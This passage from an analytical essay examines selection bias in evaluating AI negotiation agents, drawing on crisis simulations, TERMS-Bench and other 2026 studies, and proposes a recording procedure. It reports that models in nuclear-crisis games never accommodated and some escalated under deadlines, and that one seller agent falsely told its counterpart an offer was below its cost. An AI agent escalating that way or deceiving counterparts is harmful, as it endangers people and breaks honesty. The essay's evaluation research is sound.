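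A researcher can test whether an error matters by correcting it and running the episode again. Huang and colleagues restarted runs just before a local error, both with the original step and with a corrected one. On one set of maths problems, restarting with the correction turned 49% of failed runs into successes, but restarting with the error still in place turned 42% into successes. Without the uncorrected restarts, a researcher would have credited the correction with almost all of the improvement. In four of the seven settings, correction did clearly better than restarting alone, by between 23 and 46 percentage points. Some of that benefit may have come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that wrote the corrections, supplying part of the solution as well as removing the error.

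A different paper called *Aegis*, by Kong and colleagues (2025), does the reverse, creating failures by inserting errors into successful runs. Each failure then has a successful counterpart, but the method can't show how often agents make these errors on their own.

### A trade-off that exists only among failures

Studying only failed episodes can also create a correlation between two independent causes. Suppose that one agent is aggressive in 20% of episodes and that, independently, an agent is misinformed about the other's limits in 30%. Either condition is enough to cause a breakdown. The table shows what happens in 1,000 episodes.

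| | Misinformed | Not misinformed |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 60 breakdowns | 140 breakdowns |
| Not aggressive | 240 breakdowns | 560 settlements |

Of the 440 breakdowns, 200 (45%) involve aggression. Aggression is present in every breakdown without misinformation, because nothing else could have caused it, but in only 20% of those with misinformation. Giving every agent accurate information would reduce breakdowns from 440 to 200 without making any agent more aggressive. But an evaluator who sees only the failures might conclude that accurate information makes agents more aggressive, and might even advise against providing it.

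Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. It arises here because a breakdown that lacked one cause must have had the other. The next table shows how the pattern changes when the same independent causes combine differently.

| Chance of breakdown with neither, one or both conditions | Aggression among misinformed breakdowns | Aggression among other breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 100% | 20% | 100% |
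| 2%, 10%, 50% | 56% | 56% |
| 2%, 10%, 90% | 69% | 56% |

In the second row, misinformation and aggression each multiply the risk by five, and they remain unrelated among the breakdowns. In the third row, they are especially dangerous together, so they appear positively related among the breakdowns. An evaluator who doesn't know how the causes combine therefore can't correct the relationship by assuming that selection always makes it negative.

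The 3,211 failed debates in Pitre and colleagues' study show a similar pattern. Recovery errors appeared in 94.9% of them, consensus errors in 83.4% and both in 78.6%. Two errors this common would occur together in about 79% of failures even if they were unrelated, so the overlap does not support the researchers' interpretation that the two problems are entangled. The association is slightly negative, since consensus errors appeared in about 83% of failures with a recovery error and roughly 95% of those without one.

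Almost every failed debate had at least one of the two errors, so a debate without a recovery error nearly always had a consensus error. This doesn't mean that poor recovery protects a group from bad decisions. The labelling may have added to the effect, since the model produced between three and eight labels for each failure and had to find other errors if one type was absent.

### Misjudging resolve, information and aggression

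Studying only failed episodes makes it easy to overstate resolve as a cause of breakdown. Bargaining breaks down only when neither side gives way, so the transcripts will contain refusals however resolved the agents were at the start. A label such as "stubbornness" may therefore only restate the outcome.

Resolve can also seem less important than it is if agents can see it in advance. In an invented test with 1,000 sellers, half are firm, with a high reservation value, and half are flexible. Buyers can tell which is which, so they demand a discount from only 50 firm sellers but from 400 flexible ones. Thirty of the demands on firm sellers and 40 of those on flexible sellers end without a deal. Firm sellers account for only 43% of breakdowns, even though a demand on one is six times as likely to fail. If buyers couldn't tell the sellers apart, they might make demands of 400 firm sellers too.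 Even if only 160 of those demands failed, firm sellers would account for 80% of breakdowns.

A judge who reads a failed negotiation can usually find a point where one agent misread the other, and so tends to blame private information for the failure. The judge may not notice that agents in successful negotiations were equally uncertain. In the earlier $100 game, a player who demands $70 knows as little about the other player when the demand leads to a deal as when it leads to a fight.

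Other mistakes prevent breakdowns. A buyer that wrongly thinks the seller is about to walk away may accept a terrible price, and the evaluation will record a success. A study of failures therefore misses false beliefs that make agents concede too much. Training agents to correct only the mistakes found in breakdowns could teach them to give in more readily, which would raise the success rate but make their deals worse.

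Aggression usually looks more common in failed episodes than it is overall, because parties that prefer a settlement are more likely to reach one. In the example with 1,000 episodes, it appeared in 45% of breakdowns but only 20% of all episodes. The error reverses if other agents recognise an aggressive opponent and give in. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 episodes include an aggressive agent, and its opponents concede in 98 of them. If 45 of the other 900 episodes break down, aggression is present in only 2 of 47 breakdowns, or 4%. The evaluator would conclude that aggression was almost harmless, even though the aggressive agents were getting nearly everything they demanded. Studies that count only imposed sanctions make the same kind of mistake, because they leave out cases where the target gave in to the threat.

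### Simulations that start inside a crisis

Some bargaining benchmarks include every episode, which avoids selecting by outcome. But even a complete set of simulated games can leave out the disputes that agents would have avoided.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, totaling 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The possible actions ranged from total surrender to thermonuclear launch.

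Payne reports results for all the games, so he did not select only the failures. However, each game began with a crisis already under way, so the models could de-escalate but could not decide whether to issue the first challenge. In one type of scenario, backing down could lead a state's allies to desert it. In others, the states competed for resources before a deadline or feared a first strike.

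No model chose accommodation or withdrawal, although some reduced the level of violence. This is worrying evidence about how these models behave during a crisis, but it doesn't show how often they would get into one. Forcing models into a crisis can exaggerate the risk of war. In the earlier example of a defender that resists 80% of the time, making every potential challenger issue a challenge would raise the share of disputes ending in war from 33% to 40%. It can also hide a danger, because a model that would start many crises plays the same number of games as one that would avoid them.

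Assigning models to crises does have the advantage of ruling out selection into the crisis as an explanation. Payne found that conflict accelerated when both sides were highly credible, which resembles Fearon's prediction that credible threats often fail. But Fearon's explanation relies on some challengers staying out, which no model in Payne's games could do, so the cause must be something else. Perhaps the models that most reliably carried out their threats were also the most willing to escalate. With only three models, it would be hard to separate credibility from their other traits.

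Selection can also occur after a game begins. In 86% of the games, one side won early by a knockout. Threats on later turns therefore come only from games that neither side had yet won, and long games contribute more turns than short ones. Pooling all turns to measure how often threats worked would give extra weight to games that were hard to settle.

The choice of scenarios matters too. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended scenarios but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline threatened defeat. An evaluator who ran only open-ended games would have missed this, and one who ran only games with deadlines might have taken it for the model's normal behaviour. To estimate the risk in actual use, an evaluator would need to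 know how often the model would face such a deadline and whether it would let the dispute get that far.

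## What must an evaluation record to tell resolve, information and aggression apart?

Fearon's reversals occur because challengers that expect resistance stay out of a dispute unless they are willing to fight. AI agents may not look ahead in this way, so an evaluator should check whether they do before using his argument to interpret breakdowns in their bargaining. The records needed for that check also help to distinguish resolve, private information and aggression.

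### Do agents anticipate resistance?

The table uses the earlier worked example in which a challenger gets 1 from a concession, −0.5 from backing down and *w* from a conflict, with *w* spread evenly from −2 to 1. The last column adds challengers that ignore the chance of resistance. They always challenge, and compare fighting with backing down only after the defender resists.

| In 1,000 potential disputes | Defender resists 50% of the time | Defender resists 80%, challengers anticipate it | Defender resists 80%, challengers ignore it |
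|---|---|---|---|
| Challenges | 1,000 | 417 | 1,000 |
| Challenges that meet resistance | 500 | 333 | 800 |
| Breakdowns | 250 | 333 | 400 |
| Resisted challengers that back down | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Breakdowns with an aggressive challenger | 67% | 80% | 67% |

Breakdowns are unrepresentative in every column, since only a third of potential challengers are aggressive. But when challengers ignore the chance of resistance, breakdowns are unrepresentative only because the less resolved challengers back down at the end. Resistance then works equally often at 50% and at 80%, so there is no reversal. Such agents may also end up in breakdowns because they misread a price or run out of turns, which has little to do with resolve.

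To test for anticipation, an evaluator can tell agents how likely the defender is to resist, vary that probability independently of the payoffs, and let the agents decline to challenge. Agents that anticipate resistance should challenge less often as it becomes more likely, and the drop should come from those with the most to lose in a conflict. For example, when the probability rises from 50% to 80%, an agent with a *w* of −0.4 should stop challenging and one with a *w* of 0.8 should continue. If both cut back equally, they may just be reacting to an alarming number in the prompt. A harder test would replace the number with a record of the defender's past responses, because agents in actual use would have to estimate the probability themselves.

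Three studies from 2026 provide partial evidence. They show how agents respond to what they know about the other side, and how much an evaluator would miss by reading only the breakdowns. None gave agents a separate choice about whether to enter a negotiation, so they can't show whether agents would stay out of disputes.

### A benchmark in which some deals are impossible

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, which tests language models as buyers or sellers haggling over a single price. Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 episodes against a simulated counterpart whose reservation value, urgency and bargaining style the evaluator knew. In 600 of the episodes, the buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum, so the right result was no deal.

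Twelve of the models reached a deal in at least 95% of the 1,200 episodes where one was possible. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, at 52%. The table gives counts for three of the models, calculated from the published rates.

| | Possible deals missed | Correct endings without a deal | Share of the available gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 600 | 69% |
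| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 1 | 600 | 52% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 574 | 600 | 19% |

If every ending without a deal were counted as a failure, Claude Opus 4.6 would appear to have failed in a third of its episodes, even though about 99% of those endings were correct. Its breakdowns would also look almost the same as Doubao's. Doubao gave away much more of the available gain, but that difference is visible only in the deals.

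TERMS-Bench also logs whether the agent left, the counterpart left or time ran out. In episodes where no deal is possible, an agent that recognises this and leaves is more competent than one that keeps haggling until the counterpart gives up. Under a known rule, the counterpart can leave only from the fifth of the ten rounds onwards, and only if the agent's offer is worse for the counterpart than its own reservation value. If the offer misses that value by a tenth of the price range, the counterpart leaves with a probability of 18% in round five and 50% in round ten.

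Zhang and colleagues tested whether private information was holding an agent back by rerunning the same episodes with different information. In one version the agent had to infer the counterpart's type, in another it received the correct probability of each type given the talks so far, and in a third it was told the true type. They compared the agent's earnings in each version with those of a near-optimal computed strategy.

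Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities closed only 1% of the gap between its ordinary earnings and those of the computed strategy. Telling it the counterpart's actual type raised its earnings above that strategy's, so it mainly lacked information that nobody could have inferred from the talks. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap remained even when it knew the counterpart's type. A reader of its failed negotiations would find many misjudgements about the other side, but correcting them would have raised its earnings very little. An evaluator could make the same comparison for breakdown rates.

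The results give some reason to doubt that these agents learn about their counterparts the way signalling theory assumes. The leading models' stated beliefs about the counterpart became no more accurate over ten rounds, and sometimes became less accurate. All 13 models also captured less of the gain when the counterpart's language gave honest clues about its style. But an agent's stated beliefs may not be the ones that guide its offers.

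Some of the simulated counterparts have an "aggressive" style, meaning that they bargain hard, but they still prefer any price within their limit to no deal. Aggression in the sense used here, preferring conflict even to the status quo, can't arise from this benchmark's payoffs, because both sides get zero without a deal, just as if they had never met. The other two studies have the same limitation.

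### A comparison with rational bargainers

A benchmark for rational behaviour can show how much delay or conflict private information should cause. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compares the behaviour of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side chooses its best strategy given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly. A buyer and a seller have ten rounds to agree on a quantity of a product and a payment. The buyer knows whether demand for the product is high or low, while the seller thinks both are equally likely. A profitable deal always exists.

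The study covers 9,840 negotiations. In the main set of 2,160, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. Only 24 of these ended without a deal, and nearly all involved the weakest tier of models. In another 138, one side accepted a contract that would lose it money, despite instructions to reject such contracts. The buyer paid more than its expected revenue in 109 of these, and the seller accepted less than its costs in the other 29.

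Someone who read only the 24 breakdowns would conclude that the weaker models needed to be more willing to agree. Acting on that conclusion could easily have increased the number of loss-making contracts, which were already almost six times as common as breakdowns. Breakdowns accounted for only about a quarter of the value that the agents failed to create, while poor terms in otherwise sensible deals accounted for 63% and loss-making deals for the remaining 12%.

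None of a further 1,440 negotiations between leading models from different companies broke down, but sellers using Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 21% of the gains against buyers using Google's Gemini-3-Pro.

The agents took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. The equilibrium already allows for private information, so most of the delay must have another cause. Rational parties would settle at once if the buyer made the first offer, because the offer would reveal the buyer's type. If the seller went first, only low-demand buyers would need a second round. The agents took almost exactly as long whoever went first (2.97 and 2.99 rounds), and only slightly longer when demand was low. This comparison can't show how much each cause contributed to the breakdowns, because there are no breakdowns in the equilibrium.

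The evidence of anticipation is mixed. Liang and Xu classified the agents' reasoning turn by turn. In the average negotiation, buyers with low demand tried to reveal it in 65% of turns, while buyers with high demand tried to reveal theirs in 22%. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 14% of turns, and the reverse happened in only 1%. This makes sense if buyers are thinking about what the seller will infer, since a buyer who seems to have low demand can expect better terms. However, impatient buyers posed least often, although the theory predicts that they should pose most often. Sellers who went first typically offered a quantity close to the average of high and low demand, whereas in equilibrium they would make an offer that leads the two types of buyer to respond differently. The agents seem to grasp the general logic of signalling but don't adjust their behaviour properly to their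 incentives.

### Changing what agents know

The most direct way to test whether private information causes breakdowns is to remove it and leave everything else the same. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten models in three kinds of market. In the bargaining experiment, a buyer and a seller exchanged price offers under a limit of two, four or six messages. Depending on the condition, the agents knew only their own value or cost, also knew that a profitable deal existed, or knew both sides' exact figures. Each model played 30 negotiations for every combination of information and message limit. A deal was always possible, so every breakdown was a missed deal.

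With a limit of four messages, GPT-5.1 had nine breakdowns in 30 when the agents knew only that a deal existed, and two when they knew the exact figures. But the deals also became far less equal. On a scale where an even split scores 1 and a breakdown scores 0, the average deal fell from 0.84 to 0.24, equivalent to a split of about 94 to 6. Someone who saw only the breakdowns would miss this and conclude that full information had nearly solved the problem. With a limit of six messages, knowing the exact figures reduced Grok 4.7's breakdowns from six to none, while its average deal fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

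These results are good evidence that uncertainty about the other side's exact limit caused some of the breakdowns, because the markets, instructions and models were the same in both conditions. The samples are small, though. The 30 negotiations use only 15 pairs of values and costs, and the reported confidence intervals don't account for how much a model's answers might vary if it played the same market again.

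In the auction experiment, more information had the opposite effect. Three buyers and three sellers submitted prices once, simultaneously, and a matched pair traded only if the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price. When the agents knew everyone's exact values and costs, rather than only their order, sellers in all ten models asked for more above their costs, and buyers in nine offered less relative to their values. Claude Opus 5.5 realised 64% of the possible gains, compared with 95% when it knew only the order. The same model with the same payoffs had therefore made most of the failed trades when it knew less. Someone who saw only the failures would see sellers demanding high prices and buyers refusing to pay them, and would probably blame stubborn agents.

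Erdogan and colleagues also found signs that agents look ahead in simple situations. With only two messages, the second agent can only accept or reject, so the first should demand almost all of the gain if it knows both figures. GPT-5.1 did so. Among completed deals, its sellers kept 97.3% of the gain when they went first and 0.4% when they went second. But in the auctions, agents seemed to demand more without allowing for the other side doing the same. Even rational traders might fail to coordinate there, though, because many different prices would suit both sides.

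Erdogan and colleagues' study has a selection problem of its own. In six-message bargaining between copies of GPT-5.1, the first agent raised its demand in 13 of 17 last possible offers when the agents had full information, and in 2 of 5 when they knew only that a deal existed. The researchers warn that information also changed which negotiations were still unresolved by then, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the deadline.

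### What to record

These studies and the earlier models suggest a procedure for evaluating agents in situations that could end in conflict.

1. **Keep every episode.** The log should include episodes in which an agent had the opportunity to make a challenge and did not take it. Without them, an evaluator can't distinguish an agent that seldom starts disputes from one that had few chances.
2. **Assign reservation values and record them.** The evaluator sets what each side gets from the status quo, a concession, backing down and a breakdown, and logs what each side knows about the other. Drawing these independently keeps resolve from being tied to information by accident. Some episodes should make a breakdown better than the status quo for one side, since otherwise the payoffs leave no room for aggression.
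3. **Separate correct walk-aways from missed deals.** The recorded values show whether any deal would have suited both sides.
4. **Report a rate for each choice.** These are the share of opportunities that lead to a challenge, the share of challenges that meet resistance, the share of resisted challengers that press on, and the share of defenders that then fight. The log should also show who ended the episode and what each agent tried to do.
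5. **Let agents decline to enter.** A second set of episodes can then assign agents to disputes at random, which shows how they would behave in disputes that they would normally avoid.
6. **Replay the decision before the breakdown.** The evaluator restores the episode to that point, changes one thing and runs it again.
7. **Fit a strategic model.** The model estimates how agents weigh the possible outcomes when they take the other side's likely response into account.

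Two negotiations described by Erdogan and colleagues show why the third and fourth steps matter. In one, a seller with a cost of 22.4 faced a buyer who would pay up to 26.6. The seller said an offer of 25 was below its cost, although it had noted in its private reasoning that 25 would be profitable, and it later turned down 26. Someone who read only the public messages would think no deal was possible. In the other, a buyer who valued an item at 41.4 tried to accept a price of 55. A safeguard blocked the purchase, so both sides got nothing and the result looks like a refusal to agree.

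Replays can separate the three explanations if the evaluator changes a different thing for each.

| Explanation | Change made in the replay | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve | Make a breakdown worse for one agent, without telling the other | That agent gives way more often |
| Private information | Tell each agent the other's reservation value | The agents reach a deal more often |
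| Aggression | Unexpectedly offer to restore the status quo at no cost | The agent refuses |

The last test offers agents a way to back down without penalty, to separate those that want a conflict from those that have gone too far to back down without a large loss. In the worked example where the defender resists half the time, a third of the challengers at war aren't aggressive, and these would accept the offer. The offer must be unexpected, because agents that expected it would make more challenges.

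More than one test can succeed for the same breakdown. In the earlier $100 game, either raising B's cost of fighting or telling A what that cost was would have prevented the fight. The percentages of breakdowns attributed to each explanation can therefore add up to more than 100%.

The evaluator also needs replays with nothing changed, because agents often act differently on a second attempt, as they did in the maths experiment described earlier. Replays that start just before a breakdown can't show how a change would affect who gets into a dispute, so the evaluator has to rerun whole episodes to find that out, as TERMS-Bench does.

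A strategic model is easier to fit to evaluation episodes than to historical crises because the evaluator knows the assigned payoffs and can vary them. One useful model sets an agent's value for conflict equal to a constant plus a weight times its assigned payoff. A constant above zero would suggest that the agent likes conflict more than its instructions justify. It could also mean that the agent underestimates resistance, so the evaluator should fit the model to episodes where the agents know the chance of resistance.

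The standard strategic probit assumes that the two sides' errors are independent, but two copies of the same model may misread a situation in the same way. Pairing an agent with a simulated counterpart, or with a different model, makes independence more plausible.

### When labelling every episode costs too much

An evaluator can log outcomes automatically, but someone may have to read each transcript to find out whether an agent made a threat. In the earlier example of 10,000 bargaining episodes, nobody needs to read all 9,600 successes. The table uses the version in which half of the successes contained a threat.

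| | All 400 failures | Random sample of 400 successes | All 9,600 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a threat | 240 | 200 | 4,800 |
| Without a threat | 160 | 200 | 4,800 |

The odds of a threat are 240 to 160, or 1.5 to 1, among the failures and 1 to 1 among the successes. The odds ratio is therefore 1.5, whether the evaluator reads 400 successes or all 9,600, because sampling reduces the numbers of successes with and without threats in the same proportion.

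A real sample would not split exactly in half, so the estimate becomes less precise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.13 to 1.98 with 400 successes, from 1.20 to 1.87 with 1,600, and from 1.22 to 1.84 with all 9,600. Reading more than 1,600 successes therefore adds little precision.

The sample overstates how often bargaining breaks down. In the 800 labelled episodes, 55% of those with a threat fail, compared with 4.8% in the full set. To recover the true rates, the evaluator counts each sampled success 24 times, because the sample includes only 400 of the 9,600 successes. A strategic probit needs these weights, but an ordinary logit model can estimate the effect of threats without them because this kind of sampling changes only the model's constant.

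The successes must be a random sample. If the evaluator picked the longest or most heated ones, threats would be too common among them and would seem less dangerous than they are. The people or models labeling the transcripts should not know how each episode ended. To study the whole sequence of choices, the evaluator can sample separately from episodes with no challenge, episodes with a concession and episodes where the challenger backed down, and record what fraction of each group was read.

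### Where the procedure falls short

An agent may not act on the payoffs that an evaluator assigns. When copies of the same model negotiated in Liang and Xu's study, buyers using GPT-5.2 kept 38% of the gains and buyers using Qwen3-Max kept 91%, although both had the same assigned payoffs. The seller that turned down 26 also rejected a profit of 3.6 when the alternative was no profit. This could be a mistake, a failed bluff or a dislike of unequal terms, and an evaluator can't tell which from the assigned payoffs.

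Varying the payoffs helps, because an agent whose behaviour doesn't change with them must be responding to something else. But even an agent that follows its assigned payoffs closely in a test may behave differently when nobody has assigned any. The procedure shows what makes an agent fight given particular goals, but gives much weaker evidence about what its own goals would be in a dispute.

Logs from actual use rarely contain both sides' reservation values. Erdogan and colleagues describe Project Deal, an Anthropic marketplace experiment in which about seventy people told their agents what prices they hoped to get or were willing to pay, and the agents closed 186 deals. An evaluator of such a market could record both sides' stated limits, though people may not know their limits or may not want to reveal them. A company whose agent negotiates with other companies' agents will usually know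 only its own limit, and it can't replay the other side's decisions.

Knowing one side's limit is still enough to identify some missed deals. If an agent ended the talks after refusing an offer that was better for its user than no deal, the user missed a deal that the other side had proposed. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of missed deals. The other breakdowns remain ambiguous because the log can't show whether the other side would have accepted a better offer.
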